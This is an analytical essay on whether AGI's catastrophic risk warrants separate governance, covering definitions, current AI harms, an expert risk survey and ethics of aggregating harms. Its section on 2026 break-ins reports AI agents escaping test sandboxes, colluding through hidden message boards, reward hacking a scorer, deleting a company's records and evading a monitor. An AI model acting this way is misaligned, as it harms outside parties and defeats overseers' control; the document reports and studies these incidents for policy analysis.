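# Whether the catastrophic potential of AGI justifies governing it separately from other AI harms

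## What would it mean to govern AGI separately?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Some researchers, AI companies and legislators think that AGI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control, and that governments should therefore govern it through separate laws, agencies or treaties. Others think that ordinary law and general AI regulation can cover the most capable systems too, or worry that a separate regime would draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. California, New York and Illinois have each already passed a statute on the safety practices of companies that build the most capable models. The US Congress had not enacted a federal framework as of September 2026, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026).

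### AGI, superintelligence and frontier models

Definitions of AGI vary. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has described it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, more precisely requires an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this with a battery of tests of the kind psychologists give to people, scored from 0 to 100 per cent. An AGI must match the adult in every area tested, so one deep weakness is enough to fail. The models of 2024 and 2025 failed by this standard, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), with long-term memory among their main weaknesses. Models have improved a good deal since. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) disputes both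 definitions, arguing that human cognition is not itself general and that Hassabis's wording leaves out physical tasks such as locomotion.

These differences start to matter when a legal duty depends on what "AGI" means. In Section 1535 of its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress set up a committee of senior defence officials whose tasks include forecasting AI progress and planning for AGI. An earlier version of the act defined AGI as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", but the final text has no definition, as Lawfare, a US legal publication, points out. A planning committee can work without a definition, but a court would need one to fine a company for building AGI without permission.

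Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most domains. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) uses the word for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", but does not specify how much more capable they must be.

Lawmakers have mostly worked with the term "frontier model" instead of AGI. It means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, or, according to Third Way, a Washington think tank, a model at the state of the art. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists official variants such as "dual-use foundation models", from a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked, and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", from the European Union's AI Act. These terms differ in meaning but target the same small group of systems. "Frontier" is relative,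 since today's frontier model will be unremarkable in a few years, whereas AGI is a fixed, though poorly specified, level of ability. In practice, a proposal to govern AGI separately is nearly always a proposal to govern frontier models separately, on the expectation that one of them will be AGI or lead to it.

### The harms in the comparison

Catastrophic risk is the chance of a single event or process that causes very large loss of life or damage, with each statute setting its own figure for how large. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People might cause a catastrophe deliberately, for instance by using AI to make a biological weapon. A catastrophe could also result from loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines this as a situation in which nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, or in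 which the model acts on its own in ways that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did them. Mild cases of loss of control have already been recorded. In spring 2026, Reuters' Shah reports, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents. Company officials knew about this for weeks before the public did.

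The other harms are less speculative, and most of them already have complainants.

Discrimination is the most thoroughly litigated of these harms. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that companies using Workday's hiring software turned him down for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. In June 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, let most of the claims in his proposed class action go ahead, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Workday denies wrongdoing. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its tools, so even a slight bias would affect many people.

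A typical AI fraud is the "family in distress" call, in which a scammer clones a relative's voice and begs for money. AARP, the American association for older people, lists it among the AI scams known to the FBI. The bureau counted AI-related fraud for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

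The clearest case of privacy loss involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X had it make sexualised images of real people, many of them women and children. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that X Corp. and xAI had broken the country's private-sector privacy law and launched the image tool without proper safeguards.

Harm to users' mental health has reached the courts but is harder to establish. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter to kill herself. Her suit followed several similar ones, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed three more against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old, and the claims in all these suits remain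 allegations.

Job loss is the least clear case. In February 2026, the payments company Block announced that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus staff. Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders "intelligence tools" had changed what it means to run a company. But Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) adds that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, so it is uncertain how much AI contributed to the cuts.

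In several of these cases, the people affected relied on laws that are not about AI. Judge Lin applied disability and anti-discrimination law, Dufresne applied a general privacy statute, and the October suits plead negligence. But an employer who lays off staff and replaces them with software has usually done nothing unlawful.

### What can trigger a rule

Legislators can regulate the use of an AI system, the model itself, or the company that develops it.

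A use-based rule applies when somebody uses AI for a particular purpose, whatever the size of the model. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) discusses one example, the EU's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, which came into force in early December 2026. A model-based rule depends on the properties of the model, most often the amount of computation used to train it. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, notes that the EU's AI Act uses a computation threshold to pick out models for extra duties, and that the European Commission can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. Computation is easy to count but is an imperfect proxy for danger. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubt that it will be enough on its own for long, since new methods may need less of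 it.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) prefer a developer-based rule, which applies to large AI companies themselves. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill before Congress, is somewhat similar. It would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

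The incidents of 2026 give some support to rules on models and developers. Several companies' models broke into outside systems during testing, before any customer had used them, so rules about specific uses such as hiring, lending or image editing would not have applied. Workday's screening software, however, may be far less capable than frontier models, and only a rule about hiring is sure to cover it.

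### Four degrees of separation

"Separate governance" can range from a few extra articles in a law to a new international organisation. The mildest version adds duties for the most capable models to a general AI law, as the EU did with its "systemic risk" category. A legislature can go further and write a separate statute for frontier developers, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. It can also create an agency solely for advanced AI, or expand an existing office into one. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) takes the latter approach, proposing to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the federal government's main institution for frontier safety. Finally, governments could set up an international body with powers over developers in many countries.

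These four choices are separate, and none requires accepting the ones before it. A legislator could favour a frontier statute but leave its enforcement to a state attorney general who also prosecutes fraud. Another might consider national law adequate for everything except a race between countries, and so want an international body but no new domestic agency. A third might support extra duties inside a general law and consider the other three options wasteful. Writers on both sides often overlook that establishing the need for one option doesn't settle whether the others are needed.

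### OpenAI's case for separation

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has put the case for separation in three statements since 2023, and the details have moved each time.

In the first, from May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Because AI might pose an existential risk, they argued, merely reacting would not be enough. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. They also expected the world to need an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect every project above some threshold of capability or computing power, demand audits and restrict deployment. The authority would focus on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide questions such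 as what an AI may say.

They wanted no licences or audits for systems below the threshold. They conceded that existing systems had risks, but thought these were similar in scale to the risks of other internet technologies, and that holding existing systems to similar standards would "water down the focus" on the systems that mattered. They therefore had two reasons for separate governance, that a response after the fact may come too late and that a regulator with too much to watch will watch the wrong things. Neither reason shows that lighter rules are enough below the threshold. That claim depends on their estimate of how harmful ordinary AI would be, which they made before the Grok images and most of the lawsuits over chatbots.

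OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) contrasts two views of AI. On the first, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, people have time to adapt, and conventional policy should work. OpenAI placed AI at about its 2025 level in this category, asked for minimal new regulation of most developers and uses, and objected to a "50-state patchwork" of laws. On the second, superintelligence arrives at a speed humanity has not seen before. For that case, OpenAI proposed working closely with the executive branches of several countries, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. It wrote that if society cannot adapt in the usual way, typical regulation should not be expected to achieve much either. That reasoning weakens the case for an ordinary statute for frontier developers as much as the case for relying on general law.

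Ten months later the company asked for such a statute. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, called on Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", with common testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. He wanted these duties to fall on a handful of well-resourced laboratories and to spare startups and researchers far from the frontier. He said OpenAI would support state laws until Congress acted. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) calls this a reversal, which is hard to dispute for state legislation. The shift towards a federal framework was less sudden, since OpenAI's blueprint had proposed one in June, and OpenAI has kept its 2023 division between a few strictly supervised developers and a lightly regulated remainder. However, one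 of the bills Lehane endorsed departs from that division. California's SB 1119 would require risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use, regardless of how capable the model is.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in how AI is governed. When Lehane wrote, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its agents had recently embarrassed it. A high threshold would keep costs off products below it, and a single national rule is cheaper to follow than many state ones. The company is also defending lawsuits over users' mental health, a harm that oversight reserved for superintelligence would not cover. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, remarked of the June blueprint that a frontier developer had offered a full framework while Washington was still looking for an approach. On the other hand, mandatory audits would apply to OpenAI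 before almost anyone else. OpenAI's interest does not refute its argument, but it is a good reason to want independent evidence on where any threshold should lie.

Opponents of governing AGI separately reject the dividing line. One argument in Tech Policy Press is that a small model in a sensitive setting can do at least as much harm as a large general-purpose one, so regulation should follow the context in which people use AI. Others, such as Vergnolle writing about Grok, ask whether governments need more AI rules or should first enforce the ones they have.

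### Three claims that need separate arguments

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. The first is that catastrophic risk from advanced AI is large. This claim concerns how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be, and evidence about what models can do bears directly on it.

A further claim is that AGI's catastrophic risk deserves priority over other AI harms when money, staff and legislative time are short. Whether it does depends on the size of the risk, on how to weigh a small chance of an immense loss against smaller losses that are certain, and on whether regulators can do anything useful about either.

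The third claim, that the risk needs institutions of its own, is about administrative design, and a person can accept the other two and still deny it. Another bill that Lehane endorsed, California's AB 1864, would require companies that synthesise DNA or make the equipment for it to follow federal screening standards. The bill is meant to guard against biological attacks planned with AI, but it doesn't regulate AI developers or need an AI agency. Conversely, a government that thought catastrophe improbable might still want a specialist agency because its existing regulators could not hire people able to test a frontier model.

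## How large and how likely are the harms being compared?

Nobody has yet observed a catastrophe caused by AI, so estimates of how likely one is rest on expert judgement and on smaller incidents that resemble its early stages. AI already causes other harms, but the available counts seldom show how common they are.

### Routes to catastrophe

In the simplest route, a person uses AI as a weapon or to make one. Someone who intends harm but lacks the skill asks a model for help with work that used to need a specialist, such as designing a pathogen or finding flaws in the software of a power grid. If the safeguards fail, the model supplies the missing skill. The attacker still has to obtain materials or access and carry out the attack. AI raises the risk because more people can get through the early steps, and each of them can attempt more.

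Cyberattacks have gone furthest along this route. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had stopped the first documented large cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, Fortune, 2025). Ten months later Google described an attacker, probably after money, who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a team of AI agents there. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and did their own troubleshooting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). There is less evidence on biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of abuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A disrupted attempt is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show whether the person could have finished the physical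 work of making a weapon.

Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. Developers reward a model in training for completing long, difficult tasks. If the training also happens to reward shortcuts, the model may learn to get around obstacles, including the controls that keep it inside a test environment. It would then need enough skill to enter outside systems and enough time before anybody notices. To cause a catastrophe, it would also have to prevent its operators from shutting it down, and either reach systems on which many lives depend or acquire money or human help. The early steps happened in 2026, but no known incident reached the later ones.

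Power could become extremely concentrated without any accident or crime. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite an argument that power is spread as widely as it is because economies and states need people's labour, thinking and consent. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and voters can remove a government. If AI replaces much of the labour and thinking, its owners have less need to bargain with everyone else. Their profits then pay for better models, which bring further advantages. This route is the hardest to recognise early because its first stages look like ordinary commercial success.

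### What 272 experts expect

Earlier surveys mostly asked about the risk from AI as a whole. Saeri and colleagues instead used the Delphi method to have specialists compare 24 separate risks. In this method, panellists answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through its own database, recommendations from participants, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Each person rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

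The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which condensed 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks. They range from discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud to weapons and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend). Another risk, "dangerous capabilities", covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident. It overlaps with the weapons and cyberattacks category, which covers only deliberate use by people.

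For each risk, panellists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

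The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new safeguards were introduced. The table shows the average estimates for six of them.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
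| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

When the risks were ranked by average severity instead, the top five were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information. Their scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so the order among them means little. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation, chosen by 23.5 per cent.

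The detailed results match the abstract's summary of the mitigation scenario. All 24 risks stay at 5 per cent or more, and five stay above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent).

That list is a problem for anyone who wants to govern catastrophic risk through rules on frontier models. Such rules might make a biological attack less likely, but they would do little about energy use or unemployment, which the panel judged about as likely as such an attack to end in catastrophe once pragmatic mitigations were in place. Saeri and colleagues trace much of the remaining risk to market structure and the distribution of wealth, which they consider matters for competition policy and labour protection rather than for developers' safety teams.

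Other results are more favourable to frontier rules. In the panel's estimates, mitigation cut the chance of catastrophe most for risks close to the models and their makers. The cut was about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics, nine for weapons and cyberattacks, and eight for misalignment. The panel may have thought these risks easier to reduce, but they also started higher and so had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot separate the two explanations.

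### How much weight the percentages can bear

A study like this can show what informed people believe and whether they still disagree after reading each other's reasons. That is useful for events with no track record, but it does not measure how often such events happen. The statistical interval around the 21.5 per cent estimate for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, reflects how much the average might have changed with a different set of similar panellists. It does not account for the possibility that they could all be wrong in the same direction.

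The panel's figures may be too high. The panellists study AI risk for a living, some nominated themselves, and each rated the risks in their own field, where their worries may be greatest. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did (generalists with a proven record of accurate prediction). Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but they set a much higher threshold for catastrophe, in one case 800 million deaths, so their results do not contradict the panel's. Saeri and colleagues say their estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which is loose enough to allow a figure of 21 per cent to be 2 per cent.

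The definition of catastrophe is a bigger problem than the choice of panel. One expert may have been thinking of a million deaths and another of a $100 billion loss, and both count as catastrophes on the scale. A 21 per cent chance of catastrophe is therefore not the chance of a million deaths, which could be very different. Readers also cannot add the risks together, because the panel did not estimate how they are connected. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85 per cent. If they all depended on the same underlying event, it would be only 10 per cent.

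The broad ranking of risks is probably more reliable than the estimated probabilities, because a general tendency to alarm would raise every estimate. Even if the panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks were ten times too high, the chance would still be about 2 per cent in five years, which is high for harm on this scale. The study did not cover which safeguards work, so it cannot show that a separate regime would reduce the risk more than a general one. It also ended before the incidents of 2026, which provide a different kind of evidence.

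### The break-ins of 2026

Models from four companies entered real outside systems during security tests. These cases are informative because investigators could see what several of the models did and read much of the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. In each, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

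In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the episode as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic then reran the episode from various points with clearer evidence. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

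The other cases were less troubling, though not harmless. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name, and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised its surroundings were real, but kept going in most reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

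Anthropic at first called the cases closer to operational failures. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models were also at fault, because they read evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing a task. It found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the exercise. In a simulation of a similar situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and the model still took unauthorised actions. This case makes it harder to blame everything on a wrong setting.

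OpenAI's case was more serious, because its agents broke through controls instead of finding a connection left open. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May and June, agents in training found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, though the company had enabled neither. They did so again in July, during security tests, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI.

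Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many could not solve their test problem, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued anyway. Others dropped their own task and collected access and credentials for the group. The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's scoring did not include the check the agents were trying to defeat.

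OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. An alert on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had re-established their message board, prompted the investigation that uncovered their activity. OpenAI then began stopping the tests and quarantined the model mainly responsible.

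Less is public about Meta and Google. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's break-in to a configuration error, as in Anthropic's cases. Meta told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much as other companies' models had, and promised a full retrospective. Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May while the security firm Irregular was testing the models. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the models apparently retrieved no information. Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July and did not think it had to disclose them, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

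The Hugging Face attack comes close to meeting one part of OpenAI's definition of loss of control, which covers acts that would be crimes if a person did them, because the agents took private data. The part about models that nobody can shut down fits less well, because staff could stop the agents once they knew about them, and the danger came from how long they took to find out.

All of these models had been given hacking exercises, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. This suggests such episodes are rare, but it does not show how often they occur when models have both an internet connection and a problem they cannot solve. However, Anthropic's checks before release had given no sign of misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos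 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated.

### Mueller's objection

Mueller (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, argues that predictions of an AGI catastrophe assume the machine will act autonomously and have power over the physical world, without showing how it would come to do either. The objection has force because greater intelligence does not automatically bring autonomy or power. A system that is good at solving problems may have no goals of its own, and even an excellent plan has no effect until someone or something carries it out. In the subtitle, Mueller calls AGI an "illusion" that distracts digital governance.

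The Hugging Face attack answers much of the point about autonomy, and its explanation is fairly mundane. According to OpenAI, its training had reinforced elaborate forms of cheating, and exercises in teamwork had probably taught agents to cooperate where they should not. Those habits and great persistence on impossible problems were enough to produce an attack that no human directed. Mueller could reply that the agents still got their original purpose from people, and Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, which supports him. But a machine without aims of its own can still be dangerous if it will take harmful steps towards an aim that somebody else gave it.

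His claim about physical power is better supported. The agents obtained credentials, data and control of servers, which is far less than control of a laboratory or an army. At one point Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, tried and failed to find the money for one, and used a free disposable email service instead. Controlling computers can cause physical harm when they run hospitals or power grids, but none of the companies has reported that its models reached such a system.

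The objection also applies to only one of the three routes, loss of control. A person who plans a biological attack with AI supplies the intention and does the physical work. A government or company that gains extreme power through AI already has people to carry out its orders. If Mueller is right, that weakens the case for rules against loss of control but barely changes the case for rules against misuse.

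### Present harms: counts and estimates

The FBI's figure of $893 million in losses from AI-related fraud in 2025 covers only what victims reported to one agency in one country, and it leaves out victims who never realised that a scammer had used AI. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, the figure falls in the "severe" band, which runs from $100 million to $10 billion. The threshold for a catastrophic financial loss is about 112 times the FBI's figure.

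Estimates of the total damage are much larger. Saeri and colleagues raised their threshold for catastrophic harm from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial of the questionnaire, partly because existing estimates already put the annual damage from some AI risks above $10 billion. Losses of that size would add up to half of the new threshold within five years, so a present harm could become catastrophic by slow accumulation. These damage estimates do not conflict with the FBI's figure, which is a tally of complaints, but anyone comparing present harms with future ones will reach different answers depending on which they use.

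The best figure for discrimination is the roughly 1.1 billion applications rejected through Workday's tools, which measures exposure. Nobody has established how many of those rejections were unfair. If, purely for illustration, bias had decided one in a thousand, it would account for about 1.1 million rejections. The lawsuits over suicides are allegations, and counting them cannot show how often chatbots harm or help their users. The Canadian finding against X Corp. and xAI is firmer than an allegation, but it does not measure how many people the images harmed.

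The recorded number of break-ins, like the recorded number of frauds, is probably lower than the true number. Anthropic found its first three only because it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure, and it missed the fourth until a later search. Google's break-ins became public about four months after they happened.

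## How should severity be weighed against breadth?

Ranking a rare disaster against everyday harms requires a rule for weighing severity (how grave an outcome is) against breadth (how many people it reaches). Philosophers, economists and safety regulators have proposed several such rules, and an invented example shows where they give different answers.

Harm A kills 2,000 people every year, for certain. Harm B has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing a million people and otherwise kills nobody. Harm C kills nobody but costs each of 50 million people $100 a year. A is a steady toll of deaths like the one alleged in the lawsuits over chatbots, but much larger. B stands in for an AI catastrophe, and C for small frauds and overcharges.

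### Ranking by expected value

The simplest rule is to multiply the size of each outcome by its probability. By this rule, B causes 10,000 expected deaths a year, five times as many as A. To compare either with C, economists need to put a dollar value on a death, which they estimate from what people will pay for a little more safety. If people typically pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, then 10,000 people together pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. At $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, B costs $100 billion a year, A $20 billion and C $5 billion.

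This order is sensitive to the estimates behind it. A would rank first if B's yearly probability were below 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the estimate used here, and expert estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe could easily be wrong by that much. C would rank above A if the average loss rose above $400, or if more than 200 million people lost $100 each.

Some critics of expected value object that it allows small losses to outweigh deaths if enough people suffer them. Others object that it counts a million deaths in one event as no worse than a million deaths scattered over centuries, although the single event might also destroy the hospitals and governments that survivors need.

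### Can small losses outweigh deaths?

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) starts from two common judgements. Many people would save a large number of people from being bedridden for life rather than save one person from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Maximising expected value is not consistent with both judgements, because enough minor harms always add up to more than one death.

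Voorhoeve's alternative is Aggregate Relevant Claims, which Tomlin (2017) sets out in *On limited aggregation*. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker adds up the claims that count, weighted by strength, and satisfies the group of claims with the larger total. A $100 loss is too small to count against a death, so C drops out of the comparison with A, and would do so even if it reached everyone on Earth. The usual defence is that nobody suffers the whole $5 billion loss, since it is spread across fifty million people who lose $100 each.

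A regulator should still be careful with averages. A mean loss of $100 may hide several thousand people who lost their savings, and their claims might well count against a death. The principle itself also runs into trouble when a group contains claims of differing severity. In one of Tomlin's cases, a rescuer can save either one dying person or ten people facing severe impairment, and under the principle should save the ten. Tomlin then adds ten people facing mild impairment to each side. On one reading, the ten who join the dying person count, because they compete only with severe impairment, while the ten who join the other group do not, because they compete with a death. Adding the same claims to both sides can therefore shift the balance towards the dying person's group.

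The philosopher Joe Horton raises another problem. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart accepts that on views of this kind, two groups that each lose a separate contest can win when combined against the two winners, but thinks supporters can live with that. For a government, it would mean that a budget settled item by item might contradict the same budget settled as a whole.

### When the deaths are only possible

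The principle cannot compare A with B on its own, because both harms are deaths and only the probability differs. One approach measures the strength of a person's claim by that person's own prospects. Suppose both harms strike at random in a country of 330 million, about the population of the United States. Each resident then has a 1-in-165,000 chance of dying from A this year and a 1-in-33,000 chance of dying from B, so everyone has a stronger claim against B.

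But under the same approach, C's small losses count against A again, although A still has the larger total. At $10 million per statistical life, a 1-in-165,000 risk is worth about $61, less than C's $100. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar similarly accepts that enough headaches can outweigh a low enough risk of death. Voorhoeve's principle seems to protect the dying only when we know who they are.

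In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster killing all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but Curran argues that he should treat the patients. She compares the choice to seeing a child choke on the far side of a dangerous road. Most people think it would be wrong not to cross, so she concludes that a tiny risk of death does not compete with a near-certain one. She also argues that, since the disaster would kill everybody or nobody, the philanthropist cannot tell the ten patients that 50 other people would have died in their place, because 50 deaths is not a possible outcome.

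Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, reaches the opposite verdict on a similar choice, favoring eight million New Yorkers who share a 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed together over 100 Texans who face certain death. The argument starts with a lottery that will kill 800 of the New Yorkers at random. Almost everyone would stop the lottery before saving one named man, even though each New Yorker's risk is only 1 in 10,000, so claims against a risk that small must count. Francis adds that a person's claim doesn't become weaker merely because other people's fates are tied to theirs. The claims therefore still count when the 800 certain deaths become a small chance of eight million, and the New Yorkers' expected toll of 800 deaths outweighs the Texans' 100.

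Francis and Curran disagree about whether it matters that the risks are tied together. Francis has the better argument from the point of view of the person at risk, for whom 1 in 10,000 is the same danger whether or not others share the same fate. Curran would reply that a decision-maker owes an explanation to the people left to die, and that "probably nobody else would have died" is a poor one. That reply depends on judging claims by the outcomes that might occur, an approach that Steuwer thinks faces a dilemma and is not yet well defined. The criticism doesn't apply to Curran's comparison with the choking child, which depends only on each person's own prospects.

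B is 10,000 times more probable than Curran's disaster. It is far from obvious that a stranger must accept a 1 per cent chance of death to save a choking child, so by her own test the claims against B may count. But Curran looks at how much a policy reduces the risk, not how large the risk was initially. Her objection would apply again to a programme that lowered B's probability by a hundredth of a percentage point.

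### Scale, scope and irremediability

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (how far anyone can restore the victims to their earlier position). A and B are both as grave as a harm can be and cannot be undone, but B affects more people, so it ranks first and A second. C affects the most people but ranks last because it is minor and a refund would repair it.

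Expected value gives the same order, but this ranking is less sensitive to probability because UN guidance gives severity more weight than likelihood. At a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, B would probably stay first, while expected value puts A ahead. This is useful when nobody trusts the probabilities, but it also means that a far-fetched route to extinction could outrank a plausible route to a million deaths. A government would therefore need another way to screen out far-fetched routes.

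How hard a harm is to undo also matters when comparing present harms. A sexualised image that has spread across the internet is harder to undo than a wrongful charge to a bank card, even if the two victims would put the same price on their loss.

### Frequency-number curves

Engineers who regulate chemical plants and dams have a more direct way to give large accidents special weight. A frequency-number curve shows, for each number N, how many accidents per year at a site are expected to kill at least N people. The regulator draws a limit on the same graph, and a site needs attention if its curve rises above the limit.

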